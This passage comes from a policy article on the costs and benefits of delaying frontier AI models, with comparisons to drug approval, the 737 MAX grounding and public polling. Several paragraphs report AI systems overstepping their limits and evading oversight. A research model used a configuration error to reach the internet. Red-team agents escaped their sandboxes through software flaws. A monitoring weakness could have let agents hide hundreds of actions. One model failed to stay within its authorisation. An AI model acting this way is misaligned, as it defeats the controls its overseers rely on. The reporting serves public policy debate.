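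Bove warned in July that the risk of another government shutdown could hinder Anthropic's share sale. The sale went ahead in November and raised $81 billion, the largest amount on record. Investors evidently accepted the risk, though they might have paid more without it.

### The pauses that developers chose

Developers also delayed their own models several times in 2026.

| Delay | Length | What the developer held back | Effect on customers |
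| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos | February to June | General release | Waited about four months |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | Training intended for deployment | No direct loss of an existing product |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models | No direct loss of an existing product |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | A release planned for October | Kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra |
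| Anthropic's next base model | At least six weeks | Start of training, from November to January | None yet; probably a later release |

Axios reported the two-week pause on 18 August. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Stopping training has no immediate effect on customers, who notice only if it delays the next product.

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's announcement to 23 October, more than three weeks later.

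This pause provides some of the best evidence on r. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the problems before training resumed. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool in popular web software, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions, so the pause also benefited people outside OpenAI.

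The evidence that the repairs worked comes mainly from OpenAI, which said it had not found an internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A regulator should have an outside team repeat the escape tests before accepting that a pause has worked.

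OpenAI had already found the flaw in GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. Once tests have revealed a serious flaw, p is close to one. A 30-day delay at $20 million a day would then be worth its cost to prevent a $1 billion harm if the developer had more than a 60% chance of fixing the problem. A delay in response to a bad test result is therefore much easier to justify than the same delay for every model.

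Anthropic postponed training its next model, though not in response to a specific incident. Amodei said on 30 November that the company wanted more time to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. A six-week delay gives up more progress as development speeds up. WPXI reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost work equals about 12 weeks at the previous year's pace.

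Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date or can confirm the new one. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These criticisms are fair, but the delay was probably real. The October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to a new model, probably the same one, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic seems to have lost more by holding back Mythos. Amodei said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

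The delay also goes further than Anthropic had promised. In June it supported a slowdown only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). A few weeks before Amodei's announcement, Zvi read the prospectus similarly.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this doesn't show that investors expected the delay to cost nothing. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and index funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining several MSCI indexes. Anthropic was also unusually well placed to wait, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and founders who control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A developer with less money or more impatient shareholders might not make the same choice.

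### How much of the lead a review would use

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A rule that bound all of them would remove much of this disadvantage, since customers could not switch to an American rival that had not waited. The companies would still lose sales while their products were less capable, but their relative positions would change little.

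Such a rule would not bind developers abroad. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate from Mozilla of just over four months. A 60-day review would use up about half of the closed models' lead, and a 90-day review about three-quarters.

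Many of the open-weight competitors are Chinese. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a lead of that length, a 60-day review would use up between a sixth and a third of it. If officials are worried about models that anyone can download, the relevant lead is probably closer to four months.

The effect also depends on what the review delays. If the government holds each finished model for 60 days while the developer trains the next one, customers get every model 60 days late, but the delay does not grow with each generation. If the developer must instead wait before using a model to build its successor, the delays can add up. After three 60-day waits, the developer could be as much as 180 days behind, which is longer than the four-month lead.

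Foreign developers may not catch up by the full length of a release delay, because those that train their models on the outputs of American models would have to wait for the delayed model's outputs. This would not help much against a competitor that makes its own advances.

The competition argument against delay is strongest for abilities that give a country a military advantage within months, such as finding software flaws. Even then, the government could still use a model while its public release is delayed. A halt to training would do more damage because it would delay the government's access too. The argument is weakest when a review finds that a model does not reliably follow instructions, since customers gain little from getting it early.

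Closed models' short lead over open-weight ones limits how much any delay can reduce deliberate misuse. If a closed model can find dangerous software flaws today, an open-weight model may be able to do so in about four months. Holding back the closed model therefore helps mainly if defenders can use it in the meantime to repair their systems. The June restriction on Mythos 5 lost much of this benefit because it also cut off defenders.

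Congress could also try to lengthen the American lead. Amodei and OpenAI support three bills on chip exports, which lawmakers were trying to add to the annual defence bill in late November. According to The Business Times, the bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, limit Chinese purchases of chip-making equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If the bills slowed Chinese developers, a review would use a smaller share of the lead. They would have little effect on models that companies have already trained.

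Customers consider price as well as capability. At Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different AI models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers may be using open models for routine work and paying more for better models on difficult tasks. If so, a short delay in releasing the best models would not immediately drive away most of the revenue. A longer delay might do so by giving customers time to rebuild their products around the cheaper models.

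### Drug approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

Drug regulators have faced this trade-off for decades. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States. Her delay did patients little harm because doctors could prescribe other sedatives.

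Delaying a medicine can also kill people. In 1992, drug companies began paying fees to fund faster reviews. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The estimates depend on how much of the speed-up came from the fees, but they suggest that regulators had previously been too slow.

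The same reform gave the FDA review deadlines, which seem to have reduced drug safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The difference might partly reflect which drugs took longest to review. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about AI bills that let a developer release its model when the reviewers run out of time. Hiring more reviewers is a safer way to shorten reviews than setting a deadline they cannot meet.

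Boeing's 737 MAX shows the harm that acting too late can do. In October 2018, one crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix to its flight-control software. It warned pilots about the problem but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other regulators had already acted.

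The grounding lasted 20 months, and by January 2020 Boeing expected it to cost more than $18 billion. An earlier grounding would probably have brought forward much of that cost rather than added to it, because the aircraft needed the repair anyway. Airlines gained less than five months of flying from the FAA's decision to wait. A regulator would have had more trouble justifying such an expensive order before any crash, but after the October 2018 crash the FAA had evidence of a specific flaw, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

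AI differs from both industries in ways that affect the formula. A company waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one, while a patient may have no substitute for a delayed drug, so the daily cost of delay is often lower for a model. But estimates of p for a new frontier model are mostly guesses, whereas drug reviewers can draw on controlled trials and a long record of earlier approvals.

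Grounding an aircraft prevents it from crashing, but a developer can still run a model internally while its release is on hold. The possible harm is also harder to limit, because thousands of copies of a model can share a flaw and act on it at the same time. A delay is therefore much more like a grounding when it covers internal use, as OpenAI's September pause did.

### Whether the rules serve the largest developers

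Critics say large developers support regulation because it protects them from competition. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, called the timing of the two companies' requests for a slowdown "very suspicious", since cheaper Chinese models were taking business from them.

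Both also think the companies' safety concerns are genuine. A company can want a rule for both safety and profit, and its motive does not determine whether the rule works, so it is more useful to ask whom the rule would burden. A compulsory wait before using a frontier model to build its successor would fall mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and their largest rivals. The spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would also exempt most start-ups. Limits on chip exports would fall on Chinese developers and chip sellers, so it is reasonable to be more suspicious when American AI companies ask for those limits.

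According to Hürriyet Daily News, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors. This supports its claim that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage, but it also explains why the company wants its competitors to face the same rules. Its own record is mixed, since it estimates that customers who broke its policies or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, before restricting or blocking their access.

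A rival can also benefit from government action without writing any rules. Amazon, which competes with Anthropic, reported the jailbreak that led to the June restriction. Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group told Fortune (2026) that Amazon did not have much to lose from a setback to the leading developer because its own models were behind. But Amazon also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so the shutdown could have hurt Amazon too. Officials should still check a competitor's report independently before acting on it, and apply the same test to other companies' models.

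Von Thun's solution is to keep companies from deciding what counts as safe. That seems right for thresholds and audit standards. Officials will still need the developers' technical advice, but they could publish it and let smaller companies and independent researchers challenge it.

### What the public wants

Most Americans would accept slower development, at least in principle. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

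But very few of the 2,051 adults polled that month in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to end AI development completely, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The activist group Irreplaceable, which began a campaign in early December to halt all frontier development, is therefore asking for more than most people seem to want.

The two preferences can conflict, because slowing American developers may reduce their lead over China. Fox News asked registered voters about this trade-off more directly in December 2025. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. The poll predates the 2026 breaches, so they cannot explain the result.

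Voters agreed much less about who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The published results don't show how long a delay people would accept or how much they would pay for it. A majority that thinks AI is moving too fast might support a 30-day test of a dangerous model but still object if the government took away a product they used every day.
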